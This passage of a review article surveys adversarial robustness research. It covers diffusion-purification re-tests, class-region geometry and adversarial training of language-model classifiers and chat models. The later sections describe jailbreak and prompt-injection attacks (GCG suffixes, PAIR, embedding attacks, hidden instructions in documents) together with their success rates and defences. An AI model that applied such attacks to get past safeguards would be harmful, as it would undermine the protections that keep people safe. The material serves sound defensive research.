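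Nie and colleagues had seen a sign of this in one of their experiments. When they removed the randomness from the cleaning steps, robust accuracy dropped to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but much of the difference probably came from randomness interfering with the attack.

How well a random defence works also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Suppose a cleaned copy of an attacked image has a 20% chance of being misclassified. The defence will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *DiffHammer* that a single test understates the risk. A majority vote over many cleaned copies would still classify this image correctly.

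Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured both cases after fixing several errors in how earlier tests had computed gradients. The table also includes GDMP, which steers the cleaning towards the incoming image, and MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the incoming one only for steering:

| Defence | Earlier figure | Lee and Kim, one copy | Majority vote | No error in repeated tries |
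|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 46.84% | 39.45% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | 16.8% | 7.03% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67% | – | 25.78% | 2.73% |

In the last two columns, DiffPure and GDMP use ten cleaned copies and MimicDiffusion uses 128, which makes the final test harder for MimicDiffusion. DiffPure and GDMP also use a larger classifier in those columns. MimicDiffusion's original figure was so high because standard software ignores gradients through the steering by default, and the incoming image affects the result only through the steering.

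Kassis and colleagues attribute the weakness to errors in the diffusion model, which is itself a neural network. An attacker with accurate gradients can make it produce an image of the wrong class, so the cleaned image may not be close to the original. They also designed smoother changes, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel. DiffPure with majority voting kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against these changes.

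*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under the same kind of attack and much better results for its own purifier. Given this record, the results for its own purifier need an independent test.

### Signs of an inflated figure, and why adversarial training lasts

Some checks can expose a weak test without a new attack. An attacker who knows the network completely should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a reported accuracy is suspect if gradient attacks do worse than gradient-free attacks or changes computed on another network. It is also suspect if accuracy keeps falling as the attack runs longer.

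Accuracy should also reach zero when the attacker can replace the whole image. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network still had 16% accuracy under such an attack, which revealed gradient masking.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied two of these checks to purifiers for web pages that AI agents read. A longer attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by 15 points and another's by 2.5. With a budget of 128/255, enough to turn a page uniformly grey, the purifiers still had 35% and 30% accuracy, although this test used only ten pages. Passing such checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust, since a better attack may exist.

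Adversarial training has held up better. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only about two points, and that of the TRADES network by between three and four. One reason is that these networks have no added randomness, sorting or cleaning steps to obstruct the gradient. Another is that a multi-step attack searches for errors throughout training, which makes them harder to hide than with a single-step attack, though TRADES with small β showed that this can still happen. Kassis and colleagues' smooth changes, which the training didn't include, reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.78%.

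### The oscillator network by the same standards

Habibi and colleagues presented their oscillator network in September 2026 under the name oscillatory predictive learning. It uses neither adversarial training nor purification, and on CIFAR-100 they reported 50.44% robust accuracy. Neighbouring oscillators pull each other into line. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on ordinary labels. They tested the CIFAR-10 network in several ways, all at 8/255:

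| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.81% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for random defences | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| PGD changes computed on a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

They also measured accuracy under Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, caused fewer errors than the gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients are useful. But changes computed on a different network caused the most errors, which suggests that attacks computed on the network itself missed many. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' network lost only about one percentage point of accuracy to changes computed on an ordinarily trained copy. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower their figure further.

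The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%. The best AutoAttack score for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is 75.28%, from a network that uses MeanSparse and scores 73.71% without it. Habibi and colleagues also compare their result with the 71.29% originally reported for DiffPure, which re-tests had already shown to be far too high.

The robustness depends heavily on the number of dimensions in each oscillator. Using four instead of two raises clean accuracy to 92.06% but lowers robust accuracy to 0.03%. Two-dimensional oscillators may really be more robust, or they may only make the gradients less useful to attacks. An attack designed for the oscillators could help distinguish these explanations, but none of the reported tests used one.

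## Measuring the regions that networks assign to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the full set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as everything it would confidently label a cat. An attack reveals little about this set because it searches for a single misclassified input near an image. They propose that adversarial examples exist because each set extends in so many directions that it passes close to every image.

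### A million samples from each region

Salvatore and colleagues define a class region as all the images for which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with random noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then run a search like PGD to raise the probability of the class. The search can change the image by any amount within the valid pixel range. They stop once the probability passes 0.9 and keep the image.

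From up to a million samples, they estimate the region's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio depends on how evenly the samples spread out in different directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

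The two-nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d), so the median ratio is about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and only 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for this estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. For the networks' regions, the estimate was still rising at a million samples, so it is only a lower bound.

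The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, where the full space has 3,072 dimensions:

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region of the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

On ImageNet, the regions that an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned to a class had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even when the target caption was a meaningless string of letters.

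The figures for ordinary classifiers may reflect little more than the noise that the search started from. N samples of evenly spread noise in D dimensions have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). For a million noise images, this gives 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the reported values. Salvatore and colleagues also found that for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the search ended very close to its starting point. So a noise image typically has every class nearby, which is remarkable, but the participation ratio then adds little about the region's shape.

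### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, including the MMA and TRADES networks and the record WideResNet from Bartoldson and colleagues. By both estimates, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions. These regions were also farther from random noise. The average squared distance from a noise image to the point where the search ended rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest, compared with an average of 512 between two random noise images. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

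Dimension also varied between classes of the same network. For the fast one-step network of Wong and colleagues, with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples looked like noise. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was only 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and people could recognize the animals in the samples.

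To explain the trend, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in D-dimensional space. Two random points in the cube of possible images have an average squared difference of 1/6 in each direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, an image has to cover that whole difference to reach it. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid's own size R (the root mean square of its radii) shortens the distance:

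$$\text{squared distance}\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{d/6}-R\right\}^2$$

For radii between 6 and 30, the reported squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

### Does robustness require a lower dimension?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust unless the dimension of their class regions falls to that of human categories. Their evidence doesn't establish this, partly because it only shows that robustness and low dimension occur together. They didn't train any network to have low-dimensional class regions. The robust networks were trained adversarially, and the best ones were also larger and had more training data. Adversarial training pushes the regions of wrong classes away from photographs, which might lower the regions' dimension as a side effect.

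It is also unclear what the falling participation ratio measures. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so a probability above 0.9 stays above 0.9 after any sufficiently small change to the image. Every class region therefore has some thickness in all 3,072 directions, whether or not the network is robust. The ratio can fall without the region getting thinner. For example, if samples have a variance of 1 in every direction and the variance rises to 48 in 50 of them, the ratio drops from 3,072 to about 249. In the actual samples, the variances shrank in some directions as robustness rose, so part of the drop seems to be real thinning.

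By the ellipsoid formula, a region has to be large as well as high-dimensional to be close to random images. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions has an average squared distance of 468 from a random image, compared with 509 for a thin 20-dimensional ellipsoid of moderate size. Even the squared distance of 50 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 7, which is four times the length of the largest change an attacker can make when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255.

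The frog region is a counterexample to a simple reading of the trend. Its participation ratio was 3,016, but AutoAttack failed on 43.21% of test images for that network, so it found no point of the frog region within 8/255 of those images that belonged to other classes.

A network could be very robust and still have regions of almost full dimension, because robust accuracy depends only on its outputs near photographs, and the samples used to measure the regions come from elsewhere. In random noise, neighbouring values differ by 85 levels on average, while in most photographs they are nearly equal. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change such a difference by at most 16 levels. Suppose a classifier used an ordinary network whenever neighbouring values differed by more than 60 levels on average, and a robust network otherwise. Its robust accuracy on photographs would hardly differ from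 the robust network's, but a search starting from noise would find the ordinary network's regions, with a participation ratio of about 3,060.

Salvatore and colleagues checked part of this by starting the search from photographs instead of noise. The distances to the truck region were slightly shorter but closely followed those from noise across the networks. So for networks that people actually train, behaviour on noise seems to be a fair guide to behaviour near photographs. But they didn't report the dimension of samples that started from photographs. The search also failed completely for two combinations of network and class, including the horse class of the record network.

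An earlier measurement found the opposite trend for a different kind of robustness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for a class within random flat slices of the image space. In three dimensions, two random lines usually miss each other, but a line and a plane usually meet. In general, two random flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. The image space has 3,072 dimensions, so if the search needs slices of d dimensions to find a class, the region for that class has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d.

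This method also gave over 3,000 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. But Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to Gaussian noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and more training data raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. The exception was averaging several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

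Higher dimension is associated with better networks in one study and with more fragile ones in the other. Both trends can be true, because resisting random noise is much easier than resisting an attacker. Applying both methods to the same networks would still help clarify how the trends are related.

Testing whether the dimension of class regions affects robustness would require changing that dimension directly. One group of networks would train without attacked images but with a penalty on dimension. Another would train adversarially, with a reward for keeping the dimension high. All would share the same design and data, and the tests would need attacks adapted to the penalty, since it could mask gradients. If the first group became robust, lowering the dimension would itself be a defence. If the second group stayed robust, the low dimension of today's robust networks would be a by-product.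 The samples used to measure dimension should start near photographs, because the hand-over trick shows how easily a network could pass or fail a test that starts from noise.

### Fifty perpendicular ways to reach the boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from real test images instead. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that alters the predicted class. They then repeated the search for up to 50 directions in total, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

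For a linear classifier, this search would soon run out of directions. With two classes, the shortest change is perpendicular to the flat boundary, so every direction perpendicular to that change runs parallel to the boundary. With ten classes there are more boundaries, but the search could find at most nine perpendicular directions that reach one, apart from the effects of pixel limits. The search found all 50 directions for each of the 100 CIFAR-10 images, so the boundaries around those images must bend.

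They compared a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table converts their figures into the share of the 100 images whose predicted class changes within a given ℓ2 distance, along the first and the tenth direction:

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary: first direction | Ordinary: tenth | Robust: first direction | Robust: tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
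| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For the ordinary network, moving a distance of 0.25 or less in even the tenth-best direction crosses the boundary on most images. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther away in both directions. The distance grows slowly and smoothly after the first few directions. A person can see the changes needed to fool the robust network by about the twentieth direction, but those needed to fool the ordinary network become noticeable only after the fiftieth.

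Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of the directions they had found. The boundary was usually close in these combined directions too, though on a few images it was much farther away. This is evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets. The distances exclude combinations where the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range, and for the ordinary network these could be more than half of the combinations. The distances are also upper bounds, as in any such search.

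They then measured the boundary's curvature, or how sharply it bends. Curvature at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. The boundary curved more at adversarial examples than at points between two test images, and more along the directions the search had found than along random ones. Adversarial training reduced the curvature in all these places. A network's training method affected both distance and curvature much more than its architecture or accuracy did.

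Adversarial training also changed which wrong classes were nearby. For eight of the ten classes, the robust ResNet-50's wrong answers around an image were spread more evenly over the other classes. With a larger network, this held for only six, so the effect may not be general.

These measurements are more relevant to robustness than samples that start from noise, but they cover only 50 of 3,072 directions. They fit the idea that wrong classes surround an image in many directions, but they don't show how many in total.

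### Margins along image frequencies

Some directions also have a visual meaning. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) measured how far an image is from the boundary when only a narrow band of its frequencies may change.

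On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was much closer at low frequencies than at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance was nearly the same at all frequencies, which suggests that networks trained on it use fine detail that people hardly notice.

Two experiments showed that the training data cause this pattern. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the pattern of distances to the boundary largely reversed on MNIST and ImageNet. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images without high frequencies, the boundary moved very far away in the high-frequency directions. This network still classified 89.67% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on the original images. But the network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% correctly when the test images had no high frequencies.

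Adversarial training increased the distances to the boundary at all frequencies, most of all at high ones. This is surprising because the attack changed the CIFAR-10 training images almost entirely at low frequencies. Apparently a small shift in the training images can make a network stop using a feature in a quite different direction. Further training on adversarial versions of just 100 images moved the boundary much farther from those images but barely moved it around 1,000 others.

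This complicates the link between robustness and low dimension. If a network ignores high frequencies, its output does not change when they vary, so its class regions are long in all the high-frequency directions. But the search for these distances ignored the limits on pixel values, so the largest distances may exceed any change possible in a real image.

### Where robust networks and people disagree

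None of these measurements involve people, although the comparison with human categories is central to Salvatore and colleagues' argument. Bartoldson and colleagues had asked people to label attacked photographs, which stay close to the originals. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested images that needn't be close to any photograph (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*).

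Researchers took four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair, they searched for images that the two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car. They made the images by adjusting 130 input numbers of BigGAN, an image generator, because optimizing pixels directly had often produced patterns that people couldn't recognize. The search kept the best of many random variations and used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

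With eight classes, six pairs of classifiers and three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Ten people saw each image.

Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the images built to expose the problem: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. By comparison, the majority answer of the other nine people matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better when all ten people agreed or when people said they were certain. On a finer score that included confidence, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, agreed weakly with people.

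The four classifiers had to average 50%, because the two classifiers behind each image always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The informative result is that all four scored so close to 50%. If one of them had categorized images as people do, people would have agreed with it in nearly all its disagreements with the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case and found that such a classifier would score between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would have left the other three averaging about 38%.

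The fairer comparison uses classifiers that were not used to make the images. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. The original four networks also did better, at 64.6% to 72.0%, on images built to make the other three disagree. Much of the near-chance result therefore comes from quirks of the classifier under test, but networks that the search never targeted still agreed with people 14 points less often than people agreed with each other.

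The way the images were chosen probably still inflates that gap. Reznik and colleagues chose them because robust classifiers, not people, disagreed about them, and the 17 other networks had similar training to those classifiers. If a search could target individual observers in the same way, people might agree less too, and they acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The percentages also don't show how often robust networks and people disagree on ordinary photographs, where such conflicts are much rarer.

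Among the 17 networks, agreement did not improve with robust accuracy or size, though a weak correlation could easily go unnoticed with so few networks. Adversarial training seems to bring networks' classifications somewhat closer to people's, since in earlier experiments on small images, people usually agreed with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. But most of these 1,008 images probably lie far outside the training budget, where adversarial training does not directly push a network's boundaries toward people's.

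## Adversarial training of language-model classifiers

Language models often serve as classifiers, for example to filter out spam or harmful content, so robustness matters for them too. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of tens of thousands. An attacker can brighten every pixel of an image slightly, but can only replace, add or remove whole tokens in text.

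### Distance between two texts

The most obvious substitute for a norm is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into another. The margin of a text is then the smallest number of edits that changes the classifier's answer.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, extended Lipschitz certificates to this distance. Their classifier turns each character into a vector. Replacing a character changes the input by at most the largest distance between two such vectors, and inserting or deleting one changes it by at most the length of the longest vector. Multiplying the larger of these two numbers by a bound for each later layer gives G, the most by which one edit can shrink the logit gap. The certified radius is

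$$\left\lfloor\frac{\text{logit gap}}{G}\right\rfloor$$

With a gap of 2.5 and G = 1, no combination of two edits can change the answer. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the method certified correct answers for 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. The method applies to convolutional classifiers, not to the transformers used as language models.

Interval bound propagation is much less useful for text. If the attacker may change any character, the interval at each position must cover every character's vector, so the box contains every text of that length.

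Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning. "The film is now worth seeing" and "The film is not worth seeing" differ by one letter, so a classifier that gets both right has a margin of one edit. Adding ten random words to the end of a review takes dozens of edits but does not change the review's verdict.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) defines adversarial examples by constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and how suspicious the text looks. In its surveys, people often judged that the alterations had changed a text's meaning or made it look suspicious. Attacks usually use another network to check that the altered sentence means the same as the original, but *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that this network has adversarial examples of its own.

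### Six tasks and a thousandfold range of sizes

Another option is to drop distance and fix the type of change instead. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, let the attacker add a short string of tokens to the end of a text. They tested two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that scores two classes, and trained the result on 20,000 examples per task. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy among the training runs:

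| Task | Question | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which chatbot conversation is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which chatbot conversation is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |

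The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible endings, so the attack can't try them all. Instead, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token, tests a sample of them and keeps the best. It then repeats the process. Howe and colleagues report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack flips. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus this rate.

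Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On IMDB, the attack changed the smallest Pythia model's classification of nearly all texts, but the largest model's classification of fewer than 20%. On Spam, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful, and on WordLength size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam. These attacks ran for only two or ten rounds, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. The results are useful for comparing sizes within a task but overstate robustness against a persistent attacker.

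An earlier measurement may help explain why size alone is unreliable. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found that an attacker needs to control about 16 to 25 bits of input to control one bit of a language model's output, and that this ratio hardly changed as models grew by a factor of about 100. A free choice among 50,000 tokens provides 15.6 bits, and a two-class answer is one bit. By this estimate, one or two tokens could be enough to flip a classifier's answer, and ten would be more than enough. The estimate is rough because Fort measured text generation rather than classification.

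### A thousand attacked texts

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts with GCG, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool. They favoured recent attacks and those with a high loss, and strengthened the attack from 8 to 64 iterations during training.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. Robustness is far harder to achieve on CIFAR-10, where PGD-trained networks still misclassify about half of the attacked test images.

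The likely reason is that a classifier can learn to ignore a meaningless ending without losing any information it needs. Tests with other attacks fit this explanation. Training on GCG also protected the models against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds 25 tokens to the end of the text, one at a time. When the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through an email, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no Pythia model was reliably robust.

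### What attack and defence cost

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each round costs more.

Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on Spam after different amounts of adversarial training. For every model size, the computation needed rose with the amount of training at a slope below 1 on logarithmic scales. If the slope were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple the training to double the computation the attacker needs. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their computation.

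The slope doesn't account for the defender training the model only once, while the attacker has to use computation on every text. In one comparison on Spam, an attack that used a millionth of a model's pretraining computation per email succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, as much as attacking ten emails, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

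As models grew, the computation needed to attack them also rose relative to the computation needed to defend them. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could take more computation to attack than to defend. This extrapolates from models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and assumes that attackers keep using GCG. A more efficient search would immediately reduce the computation an attacker needs. But the defender also has to search for attacked texts during training, and Howe and colleagues note that a more efficient way to do this could favour the defender.

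### Small changes to embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so a trainer can attack them with gradient steps, as PGD does with pixels, even though the altered vectors don't correspond to any real text.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to train chat models, which have to choose between answering a request and refusing it. For a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, the loss is

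$$-\log f_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)+\log f_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)$$

E(x) is the list of token embeddings for x, and f is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The attack searches for the change δ* that makes the harmful answer most likely while moving each token's embedding by at most ε. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely with this change applied. One version, CAT, adds an ordinary loss on harmless conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Another, CAPO, instead discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

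Embedding attacks take less computation than GCG because they avoid its search over token swaps. The gradient with respect to a token only roughly predicts the effect of swapping it, so GCG has to test its candidates one by one. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, uses five attack steps with about 500 candidates each, or 2,570 passes through the model per example. An embedding attack changes all the embedding vectors at once and needs ten forward and ten backward passes. A full training run with embedding attacks took at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, though part of that difference comes from shorter runs and smaller batches.

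Nothing guarantees that the protection carries over to real text. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 30% of the typical length of an embedding. If two embeddings have that length and are perpendicular, they are 1.4 lengths apart, so swapping even one token can go far beyond the training budget. In practice, much of the protection did carry over. The table gives success rates for GCG and for PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, along with the share of harmless requests that the model answered:

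| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

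Each test used only 40 requests, so one request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The same fine-tuning without embedding attacks changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 points, so training on these attacks does seem to cause the improvement. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives some theoretical support. For a simplified transformer, it proves a bound on the error under attacks on real inputs, and the bound falls as the embedding budget grows.

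A trainer can also attack the activations deeper in the network. If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g the part after it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hoped that perturbing hidden activations during training would cover failures that are hard to find by searching over inputs. Unlike pixels, which share one scale, hidden units can have very different ranges, so a perturbation of size ε may be negligible for one unit and huge for another. Rescaling the units made no clear difference in the paper's tests.

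Researchers trained a classifier to detect descriptions of people getting hurt, attacking the third of its 24 layers during training, and tested it on misleading texts written by people. This improved the trade-off between clean and robust performance by only 1.1% more than embedding attacks did. On ImageNet, the corresponding advantage over pixel attacks was 68%.

In later tests, more varied attacks defeated much of the protection from both kinds of training. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that at least one of five attacks succeeded on 75% to 94% of harmful requests.

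### Which lessons carry over from images

More varied training data helps with text as it does with images. Hu and colleagues attributed the failures to training sets that cover too few ways of phrasing a request, and used a text generator to add 1,600 prompts. Training on these prompts combined with embedding attacks lowered the worst-case attack success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 36%, compared with 88% for either method alone. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the combination lowered the rate to 18%. Both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

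Protection also depends on which changes the training includes, as with images. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, showed this for rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. One attack swaps words in an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. The other inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises:

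| Training | Word swaps: success | Average swaps | Inserted sentence: success | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Embedding changes | 97.6% | 76 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Word swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Inserted text | 100% | 52 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

The average counts a failed attack as 512 swaps, the search limit, so it is only a rough estimate of the margin in edits. Training on embedding changes raised the average much less than training on real swaps did.

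The loss of clean accuracy seen in image networks, by contrast, doesn't occur in these models. None of the rerankers ranked worse than the ordinary one on unaltered text, and Howe and colleagues' classifiers also kept their accuracy. A text model can ignore an inserted sentence or a meaningless ending without losing information about the right answer, whereas an image network may have to give up features that are useful on ordinary photographs. In Xhonneux and colleagues' table, however, all the adversarially trained chat models scored lower than the originals on a test of conversation quality.

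Two other problems with adversarial training of image networks look milder in language models. Training image networks with one-step attacks often collapses, but on Gemma-2B, one-step CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, slightly more than ten-step CAPO did. This result comes from a single experiment tested with one attack. Image networks also quickly lose robustness to changes larger than those used in training. For language models, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that training on short added strings protects against quadratically longer ones.

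Text lacks an attack that takes little compute and also produces inputs an attacker could use. PGD on pixels does this for images, but embedding attacks produce vectors that no text can reproduce. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared text attacks with embedding attacks for training a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Training on fixed text attacks lowered the attack success rate from 98.1% to 1.8%. Six versions that optimized ten extra embedding vectors lowered it to between 2.2% and 7.0%, and one of them cut the model's score on a knowledge test from 46.5% to 25.9%. These versions added vectors to the text instead of slightly changing existing tokens, so the result may not apply to CAT.

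Chen and colleagues therefore went back to searching over text, with 240 attempts per training example. Attackers with up to 800 tries per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the resulting 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 78.8% against an earlier defence trained on fixed attacks. Part of that gain comes from a new training loss rather than from the search.
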